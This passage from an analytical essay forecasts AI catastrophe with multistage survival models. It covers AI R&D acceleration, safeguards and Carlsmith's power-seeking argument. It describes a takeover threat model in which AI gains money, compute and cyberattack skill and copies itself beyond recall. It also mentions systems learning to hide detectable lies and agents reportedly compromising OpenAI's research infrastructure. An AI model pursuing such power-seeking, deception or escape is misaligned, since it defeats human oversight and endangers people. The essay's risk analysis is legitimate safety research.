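Alternatively, a stage might need a fixed number of doublings in computing power, as it would if each doubling produced the same improvement. Steady exponential growth in computing would then produce constant stage rates. Computing power doubles 2.6 times a year at sixfold growth but only 1.3 times at 2.5-fold growth, so the stage rates would now be about half their 2023 level. If the baseline rate of 0.5 a year was the rate in 2023, the present rate would be about 0.26, and the chance of finishing within five years would be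 1%.

The same chip data can therefore mean that the stages are speeding up enormously or that they have slowed by half. The choice between these readings changes the forecast far more than the exact growth rate does.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI assistance is a second influence on the rates. The main direct evidence of its size is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

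METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's rough guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

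These figures show how sensitive the baseline chain is. Suppose its rates described the earlier pace and every stage has since sped up by the same factor:

| Speed-up | Stage rate per year | Chance of finishing within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1.1× | 0.55 | 14% |
| 1.4× | 0.7 | 27% |
| 1.5× | 0.75 | 32% |
| 1.9× | 0.95 | 51% |
| 2.8× | 1.4 | 83% |

The confidence interval alone runs from 32% to 83%. Also, the index measures performance on well-specified tasks, so a speed-up of 1.9 on the index need not mean the same speed-up in building robots or in anything else the chain requires.

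Outsiders can check only part of the study because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone fit one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on the models that Anthropic had not released.

METR had reasons to look at test scores instead of asking staff how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. That result describes the models of early 2025, but it shows how unreliable such impressions can be. Speed can also differ from value. METR (2026) explained in a later survey that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that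 were not worth doing before.

Other measurements describe how much work AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

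The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's later figures. Agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. On that measure, the second stage of the baseline chain was not complete in August.

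If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For a speed-up of 1.9 to come mostly from AI, AI would also have to help with much of the work it doesn't lead, or make that work better. This is plausible, since researchers use agents all day, but it means that AI began to speed up research well before it did most of the research. The acceleration therefore starts before the second stage finishes, contrary to what the simple stage-by-stage version assumes.

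A single measurement of 1.9 also can't show whether the speed-up will compound. If the rates rose once, from 0.5 to 0.95 a year, and then stayed constant, the baseline chain would have an even chance of finishing within 4.9 years. If they doubled every year, it would have an even chance of finishing within 2.9 years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the acceleration continuing to compound, which is uncertain.

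### What could slow the stages down

The parts of research that AI can't do limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A 100-hour project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

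Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding deserves some weight because METR saw internal data, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

Money is a more visible constraint. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would raise that to about $640 billion a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep expanding, these companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings, so growth would depend on how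 willing lenders and investors are to fund it.

Shortages of electricity and chip components could slow growth too. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. In 2025 the supply of chips depended mainly on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which connect a processor and feed it data. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined such limits up to 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. That makes a sudden halt from physical limits less likely, though growth could still slow.

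Governments or developers might also slow AI deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but about 85% of the lost computing went to work on other models. This was a small test, but it suggests that a rule covering one model may have little effect on the overall pace.

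A broad halt would have a larger effect, which can be calculated from operational time. If all work on the five stages stopped for a year, the baseline chain would have only four years of progress by year 5, and its chance of finishing would fall from 11% to 5%. If the rates double every two years, the effect also depends on whether the halt stops that growth. Without a halt, the chance of finishing by year 5 is 80%. A halt throughout year 3 lowers it to 65% if companies keep adding chips and resume at the speed they would otherwise have reached, or to 44% if the growth in speed stops as well.

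### Would a better clock restore constant rates?

A defender of the model could accept that the rates per year change and replace years with effective computing power, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Each stage might then have a constant chance of finishing with every doubling. Davidson did something similar by counting growth in computing power, rather than calendar years, as trials.

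This is mathematically sound because it is another use of operational time. It also has a precedent in cancer research, where Webster describes newer models that measure time in cell divisions, each with a fixed chance of a mutation. Years can replace divisions in those models only if cells divide at a steady pace.

The new clock has an advantage for AI because researchers can measure chip sales every quarter, whereas they have at most one or two completed stages from which to estimate a rate. METR's index also gives the idea some support, since one steady rate describes its rise from March 2024 to October 2025, while computing power was multiplying.

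However, rescaling time recovers the original model only if all the stage rates change by the same factor at any given time. Progress in software may depend on computing power, but much of the fifth stage probably depends on factories, permits and supply chains. If the first four stages sped up by a factor of 1.9 and the fifth stayed at 0.5 a year, the chance of finishing within five years would be 39%, compared with 51% if all five sped up.

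The clock also has to include the right inputs. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. A clock based on training compute would therefore have missed most of the change. Adding algorithmic efficiency would help, but researchers usually estimate efficiency from how well new models perform, so they can measure its growth only in retrospect.

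Most importantly, if the stage rates depend on growth in effective computing power, forecasting a date requires forecasting that growth. Suppose the rates are proportional to the pace at which computing power doubles, and the baseline rates are exactly right for the present pace. If that pace continues, the chance of completing all the stages within five years is 11%. If the pace halves, the chance is 1%, and if it doubles, the chance is 56%. The forecaster therefore has to predict investment, chip production, electricity supply, algorithmic progress and government policy instead of predicting directly how the stage rates will change.

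Forecasting these changes is difficult even one year ahead. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the rates of all five stages rose by those factors, the five-year chance of catastrophe would be 16% to 23%, compared with 51% under METR's central estimate.

The stages can also change the speed of the clock. Once AI systems carry out most AI research, algorithmic efficiency should grow faster, so the date the second stage finishes affects how quickly operational time passes afterwards. The formula for τ(t) assumes that a(t) is known in advance and does not depend on the chain's progress. With this feedback, a forecaster has to simulate the stages and the clock together and estimate how strongly each affects the other.

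## When the stages are not independent

The forecasts so far allow the stage rates to differ from one another and to rise or fall over time, but each calculation treats the rates as known. With known rates, long waits at some stages tend to offset short waits at others. If the waits tend to be long together or short together, they offset each other much less.

The stages might not be independent for three main reasons. The overall pace of AI progress is uncertain and would affect every stage. A single advance, such as a much better way of training agents, might complete several stages at once. Completing one stage might also make another easier or harder.

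### An unknown pace shared by every stage

Suppose all five stages have the same rate, 0.5 a year multiplied by a factor Z that stays constant over time. If Z is 2, each stage takes one year on average instead of two. Uncertainty about Z is shared-rate uncertainty. It differs from calendar-driven acceleration, in which the rates change from year to year along a known path.

If a forecaster thinks Z is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average pace is the same as in the baseline chain. The chance of finishing in the first year is 0.11% at the fast pace and almost zero at the slow one, which averages to 0.05%, about three times the baseline figure. By year 20, the chain is almost certain to be complete at the fast pace but has only a 56% chance at the slow one, which averages to 78%, compared with 97% for the baseline.

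An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spreads Z more widely, with a 39% chance that it is below one half and a 14% chance that it is above 2. It also leads to an unusually simple formula. By year t, the chain has had tZ years of progress at the baseline rates, which is its operational time. Because Z is exponential with a mean of 1, this amount is exponential with a mean of t. The rest takes four steps:

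1. In operational time, stages finish at rate λ, and the available time runs out at rate 1/t.
2. The chance that the next stage finishes before the time runs out is λ/(λ + 1/t), which equals λt/(1 + λt).
3. Both waits are memoryless, so after each completed stage the race starts again with the same odds.
4. The chain must win k of these races in a row.

The result is

P(finished by t) = (λt/(1 + λt))ᵏ.

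At year 5, λt is 2.5, so the chance of winning each race is 2.5/3.5, or 71%, and the chance of winning all five is 19%. The middle column of the table below uses a narrower distribution for Z, a Gamma with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Year | Pace known | Pace moderately uncertain | Pace exponentially distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 56% | 49% | 40% |
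| 20 | 97% | 83% | 62% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Early dates become more likely for the same reason as when the number of stages was uncertain, because a fast pace can raise a tiny probability a lot, while a slow pace can hardly lower it. If Z is 3, the chance of finishing in the first year is 1.9%, over a hundred times the baseline figure. The chance of finishing by year 20 falls instead, because the baseline figure is already 97%, so a fast pace can add at most three percentage points, while a slow pace can remove most of it. The exponential and baseline curves cross just after year 7.

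With the exponential factor, the chain has an even chance of finishing by about year 13.5, compared with year 9.3 in the baseline. The average waiting time is infinite, because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero. Some of the drop at year 10 comes from holding the average pace at 1, since an exponential distribution with that average has a median of only 0.69. If we set the median to 1 instead, the chance of finishing is 1.3% by year 1, 29% by year 5, 52% by year 10 and 72% by year 20. The increase in early risk is therefore a firmer result than the decrease around year 10.

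When stages share a pace, a forecaster can also learn from how long the completed stages took, not only from how many are complete. If five years pass with no stage complete, the expected pace under an exponential factor falls to 0.29 of its original value, and the chance of finishing in the next five years is 1.3%, compared with 11% if the rates were known. If two stages finish in the first year, the chance that the other three finish in the following five years is 72%, compared with 46% with known rates.

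### What mixing does to a fitted curve

Cancer researchers face a similar problem, because some people are at much higher risk than others. *Heterogeneity in multistage carcinogenesis and mixture modeling* uses records of lung cancer in white Americans born in the 1880s, 1890s, 1900s and 1920s. In the older generations, rates peak at about age 80 and then decline. A single multi-stage model for the whole population fitted so badly that its predictions were useless above age 30. A model with a small high-risk group and a large, almost immune group fitted very well. The high-risk group made up 2.1% of men born in the 1880s and 7.7% of men born in the 1920s.

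In the two-group model, the cancer rate for the whole population falls even though no individual's risk falls with age. High-risk people get cancer first, so the people who remain are increasingly those who were never likely to get it.

The single model was also misleading about why later generations had more lung cancer. In that model, early mutations became up to six times as frequent in men from one generation to another. In the two-group model, that mutation rate was nearly unchanged and most of the increase came from a larger high-risk group, which is easier to believe given the spread of smoking. But the two-group model would fit just as well if the groups differed in some other rate, so the data are good evidence that people differ but help little in working out how.

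In an AI forecast the mixture is of possible worlds instead of people, but the mathematics is the same. With an exponential Z, the baseline chain's forecast hazard rises to about 0.065 a year around year 5, then falls to 0.056 by year 10 and 0.037 by year 20. In each world the hazard only rises, but the forecast hazard falls because each year without a catastrophe makes a slow pace more probable. A government could easily credit its safety policies for a fall that came only from people learning they were probably in a slow world.

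Mixing also hides the number of stages. The exponential version has a 25% chance of finishing by year 6.3 and a 50% chance by year 13.5. An analyst who fitted equal stages with a known rate to those two dates would conclude there were only one or two stages, when there are five.

### One advance that completes several stages

The second, third and fourth stages of the baseline chain are automated research, acquiring money and computing power, and skill at cyberattack. All three might come from one advance in training agents to pursue long goals. They would then merge into a single stage, and the chain would have three stages instead of five:

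| Chain | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate stages | 0.02% | 11% | 56% |
| Three stages, two years each | 1.4% | 46% | 88% |
| Three stages, with the merged one taking six years | 0.5% | 23% | 60% |

In the last row, the average total time is still ten years, because the merged stage takes as long on average as the three stages it replaced. But the chance of finishing in the first year is about thirty times the baseline, because one unusually short wait can now take the place of three.

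The stages might merge only rarely. Suppose they usually finish one at a time, but an advance that completes whatever is left of the first four arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once in twenty years on average. The fifth stage, large-scale physical action, still takes two years on average, because a new training method would not build the factories it needs. The chance of finishing all five is then 1.1% by year 1, 23% by year 5 and 69% by year 10. Including the advance raises the first-year risk about sixtyfold, even though it is rare enough that most forecasters would leave it out of the model.

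### One stage that changes another

If completing one stage changes the rate of another by a known amount, the exact formulas still work. But usually it is unclear even whether it would speed up or slow down the other stage. For example, automated research could speed up the last three stages, but it could also alarm banks, cloud companies and governments into making it harder for AI systems to get money, computing power and network access.

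If completing the second stage doubles the rates of the last three, the chance of finishing by year 5 rises from 11% to 30%. If it halves them, the chance falls to 2.5%. A forecaster who thinks these two cases are equally likely should put the chance at 16%. This average is above 11% because the chance has more room to rise from 11% than to fall, as it did with the fast and slow paces.

This kind of dependence at least gives some warning. Unlike an unknown general pace, which affects the chain from the start, it has no effect until the second stage is complete. Researchers could then measure whether work on the later stages had sped up.

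### How closely AI abilities move together

Benchmark scores are the main evidence on whether AI abilities share a common cause. Researchers use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for intelligence tests, to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

One such quantity explains most of the differences between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its data come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks,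 well above the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests.

These numbers are weaker evidence for a shared pace than they appear. Newer models are better at almost everything, so two skills that improved for unrelated reasons would still be correlated across models from different years. When Krakauer ran a fairer test by first removing the effect of release date, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's slightly different measure, the share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points. A large common factor remains in both cases, so a model that is better at mathematics than its release date would predict tends to be better at programming too.

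Models' abilities are still uneven in places. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score that predicts its benchmark results well, but it also describes a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which means strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. In predicting scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, Zhu found that several factors explained 81% of the variance and one overall index explained 77%. The overall index did better with a different family of prediction methods.

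Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. After Krakauer removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. If five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero. This alone forces an average correlation of around −0.25, so it explains much of the negative result. More interestingly, the leftover scores on hard mathematics correlated positively with those on hard science questions, and simple arithmetic with programming.

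This evidence supports a common cause for the software stages only indirectly. Benchmarks compare models with each other, but the chain depends on whether a decade of slow progress in one ability would also be slow for another, and we have only one history to observe. The benchmarks also don't cover the fifth stage. If the first four stages share an exponential factor and the fifth keeps a known rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of completing the chain is 0.14% by year 1, 15% by year 5 and 40% by year 10. Leaving the fifth stage out of the shared pace removes most of the first-year risk that sharing adds, but makes almost no difference to the risk by year 10.

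### Long tasks as chains of steps

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used survival mathematics to reanalyse METR's results for AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

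The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord could check this against data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. A natural explanation is that a long task has many steps, the agent must get every one right, and it rarely recovers from a mistake.

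Ord's model resembles the Armitage-Doll model in reverse, because an agent fails as soon as one step goes wrong, whereas an AI catastrophe in the baseline chain happens only when every stage is complete. Ord's model also measures time by how long a person would take to do the task, and an agent might finish a one-hour task in three minutes. A failure rate per minute of human work therefore can't be used as a stage rate per calendar year, and the half-life has no bearing on the date of a catastrophe. The research is still useful as a well-studied case in which people assumed that the steps of a sequence were alike and independent, and then tested that assumption.

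In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The new evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, which has a parameter that equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls over time. The parameter came out below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these results mean that an agent that has survived the first part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

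But mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce the same result, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. Its success rate is 73% on 15-minute tasks, 58% on 30-minute tasks, 50% on 45-minute tasks and 45% on one-hour tasks. It appears that 27% of attempts fail in the first 15 minutes, 20% of the remaining attempts fail in the second 15 minutes, and only 10% of those still remaining fail in the fourth. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

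*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. METR describes success with a log-logistic curve. Whenever that curve is shallow enough, it could have been produced exactly by tasks whose hazards are constant within each task but differ between tasks, or by tasks whose hazards rise. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't establish that the hazard falls within a task.

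Repeated runs help because consistent success or failure at the same task reflects the task's difficulty rather than luck. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data and found no 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard in more than 600 combinations of model and method. In the main analysis of the newer data, the results for nine of the ten leading models indicated a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

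Even this depends on the first part of a long task being as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested that assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The chance of completing the same step therefore depended on the rest of the task.

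A task may not need to consist of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor with strength h beats one with strength t with probability h/(h + t), so an agent would succeed less often at harder tasks even without a sequence of steps. The same formula arises if the failure rate is constant within each task but varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean λ. The chance of avoiding failure up to t is then 1/(1 + λt), which equals h/(h + t) when λ = 1/h. A plot of success against task length therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

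In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) checked whether the differences between actual results and the predictions of METR's curve were correlated. They were correlated in blocks, both between models and between tasks, so some groups of tasks went unexpectedly well or badly together. When Ududec fitted a version in which the chance of completing each step depends on having completed the earlier ones, the blocks between models disappeared, but the blocks between tasks remained. Ududec doesn't know why, and the choice of tasks may be responsible. If the tasks in a block share a skill, they are a small-scale example of stages that one advance could complete together.

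### Multiplying the chances of each stage

Many forecasters choose a date, estimate the chance that each necessary step will happen by then, and multiply these chances, without modeling waiting times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in 2023 in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, which is a demanding standard and is not a catastrophe. Their estimates included 60% for the necessary algorithms, 40% for a way to train AI faster than people learn, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour, and 46% for a massive increase in chip and power production. The software and hardware steps together came to about 1%. Including the risk of a long delay from a war, a depression or something similar lowered the total to 0.4%.

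Sanders later guessed, without much thought, 3% by 2053, and gave the pair's figure for 2100 as 41%. These numbers closely resemble what a multi-stage model would produce. A chain of five equal stages that began in 2023, averaging about 20 years each, would have a 0.4% chance of finishing by 2043, 2% by 2053 and 36% by 2100.

Critics call this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had done the first four, the same method would have put the last two at 25%, while prediction markets had them at 74%. One surprising election can't prove that a method is bad, since events with a 2% chance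 do sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky identifies three specific errors:

- People estimate each stage as they see it today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. Even those who know this rarely adjust their estimates far enough.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is another way round it.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%. Ten stages at 80% each come to 11%, and ten at 95% come to 60%, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely.

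The baseline chain shows how large the first error can be. Here is the chance that each stage is complete by year 5, given that all the earlier ones are:

| Stage | Pace known | Pace exponentially distributed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 71% |
| Second | 78% | 71% |
| Third | 64% | 71% |
| Fourth | 53% | 71% |
| Fifth | 45% | 71% |
| All five | 11% | 19% |

When the pace is known, the chances fall from stage to stage because the earlier stages have used up some of the five years. When the pace is unknown, each completed stage is also evidence that the pace is fast, which here exactly offsets the lost time. Starting with the correct 71% for the first stage and then lowering the chances as if the pace were known would therefore give too low an answer.

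Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that their factors are "massively correlated", but reply that each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Without that assumption, for example, their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman made a similar defence and asked for more evidence that the method fails before people call it a fallacy. All three are right about the mathematics, because the probability that several events all happen is always the product of the conditional probabilities, however strongly the events depend on one another. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI also multiplies conditional probabilities.

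The disagreement is about whether people can estimate such conditional probabilities well. To estimate the last factor in a long product, someone has to imagine a world in which many unlikely things have gone right and work out what else would be different there. A world with excellent algorithms and cheap AI labour by 2040 would probably also have investors eager to pay for chip factories. A figure of 46% might or might not fully allow for that, and nobody can check it against data.

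The second error may matter more for this estimate. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and cheaper chips make up for worse algorithms, so a shortfall in one step need not stop the whole process. A product of fixed requirements leaves out these cases. The baseline chain has the same weakness. An AI system that could hire people to act for it might need much less of the fifth stage, but the chain still assumes that no catastrophe can happen until the robots are available.

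## Safeguards, reversals and other routes to catastrophe

Even if AI systems had every capability in the baseline chain, something would still have to cause a catastrophe. The chain omits this step and treats the end of the fifth stage as the catastrophe. The gap between having the capabilities and a catastrophe can be very long. The United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, but decades later there has been no nuclear war between them.

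### From capability to catastrophe

One way to represent the gap is to add another wait at the end of the chain. Suppose that once all five stages are complete, a serious accident or attack occurs once a year on average, and each has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The extra wait then averages ten years. The chance of a catastrophe by year 5 falls from 11% to 1.1%, by year 10 from 56% to 14%, and by year 20 from 97% to 60%.

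Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known estimate of this gap. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true:

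| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
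| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Only the first premise is about whether the capability exists. The probabilities of the other five multiply to about 8%, so on the original figures there is an 8% chance that a catastrophe follows by 2070 if the systems become possible by then. The baseline chain puts this chance at 100%. Some of the remaining 92% may be catastrophes that come after 2070, but the difference is still large. If only 8% of completed baseline chains led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by year 10 would be 4.4% instead of 56%, even with no extra delay.

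Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human power. A system that is good at hacking would face the computer defences of its own time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. To build more computing power, it might need factories that cost billions of dollars. Rival AI systems might also oppose it.

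These numbers are very uncertain. With low and high estimates for each premise, Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The total is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a median total probability of about 9% among the researchers who reviewed the argument in 2022. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers were reluctant to divide the question into these premises.

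### A safeguard that arrives first

With constant stage rates and nothing to stop the process, a catastrophe is eventually certain. That conclusion depends on leaving out competing outcomes, such as a technical solution that makes advanced AI safe or an enforced international ban. A competing outcome can also be terrible, like a nuclear war that ends AI research.

Suppose a competing outcome can occur at any time, at a rate μ of 0.1 a year, and permanently ends the process. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose again that the catastrophe happens as soon as the fifth stage is complete. The chance of a catastrophe takes three steps:

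1. During each stage, completion at rate λ races against prevention at rate μ. Completion comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ), which is 0.5/0.6, or 83%.
2. The chain has to win this race five times in a row, so it finishes with probability 0.833⁵, or 40%.
3. The wait for whichever event comes first is exponential with rate λ + μ, or 0.6 a year. It averages 1.67 years, whichever event it turns out to be. The chains that finish therefore take 5 × 1.67, or 8.3 years on average, compared with ten years in the baseline.

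A safeguard makes the remaining catastrophes come earlier, although it doesn't speed up any chain. People have more time to find the safeguard when a chain is slow, so a larger share of slow chains end in prevention. A chain that would take five years has a 61% chance of escaping prevention, compared with 14% for one that would take twenty years. Most of the chains that finish are therefore fairly fast.

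A forecast of the form "if a catastrophe happens, it will probably happen around this date" can mislead for the same reason. If μ rose to 0.5, only 3% of chains would finish, but those would take five years on average. The conditional date would move more than three years closer even though the danger had almost disappeared.

The safeguard makes little difference at first. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the first year from 0.017% to 0.016%. It lowers the chance by year 5 from 11% to 7%, and by year 10 from 56% to 29%.

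Uncertainty about μ increases the estimated risk. If μ is equally likely to be zero or 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the chance that the chain ever finishes is 59%, because catastrophe is eventually certain with no safeguard (μ = 0).

We also have no strong reason to expect μ to stay constant. Carlsmith thinks people may well see misbehaviour in weaker systems first, and that serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. These responses would raise μ as the chain advanced. But people can notice a problem without knowing how to fix it. Training a system not to lie, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which behaviour people will notice, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, which is still unsolved even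 though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

The ratio of λ to μ matters more than either rate alone, so faster research can change the outcome even if it helps safety too. If both rates double, the chain still finishes in 40% of cases but takes half as long. If only λ doubles, it finishes in 62%. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If every stage rate rose tenfold and μ did not change, the chain would finish in 91% of cases. This is an extreme example because the stages require more than research.

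### Undoing a completed stage

A weaker kind of safeguard only undoes the most recent stage, after which the chain has to complete it again. Suppose this happens at a rate of 0.5 a year whenever at least one stage is complete, so that the chain is as likely to lose a stage as to gain one. The average time to catastrophe then rises from 10 years to 30. To see why, let each new number of completed stages be a level:

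- Reaching the first level takes two years on average, since there is nothing to undo yet.
- From then on, reaching the next level takes two years plus the average cost of falling back, which here equals the time the previous level took.
- The five levels therefore take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, which add up to 30.

The chance of a catastrophe is 4% by year 5 and 18% by year 10. If reversals came twice as often, the average time to catastrophe would be 114 years. Reversals alone only delay the catastrophe, because given enough time the chain will eventually go long enough without a reversal to finish. They work much better combined with permanent prevention, since each delay gives people more time to find a lasting solution. With μ at 0.1, adding these reversals lowers the chance that the chain ever finishes from 40% to 18%.

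This calculation treats every stage as reversible, but some AI capabilities are easier to reverse than others. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can switch the model off. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall them all. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an AI system could make so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by doing something as drastic as shutting down the internet. Even if people deleted every copy of a model, they would still know how to train another.

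The first two stages of the baseline chain, weeks of unsupervised work and automated research, are hard to undo once several developers know how to achieve them. The third is easier to undo, because banks can freeze accounts and cloud companies can cut off computing power. Better defences can partly undo the fourth, because an AI system's ability to disable a power grid depends partly on the grid's defences. The fifth depends on factories, fuel and spare parts, which people could withhold as long as they controlled them.

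If reversals can affect only the stages after the first two, the average time to catastrophe is 16 years instead of 30, so more than two thirds of the delay from reversals is lost.

People sometimes choose not to use a technology even though they still know how to build it. Carlsmith's examples are human cloning, which countries avoid mainly for ethical reasons, and nuclear power, which the United States and others cut back after well-known accidents. These are useful precedents for deliberately limiting AI, but such a limit may be harder to enforce because a stolen or published model fits on a few disks, while a reactor is large, expensive and easy to find.

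### A race between outcomes

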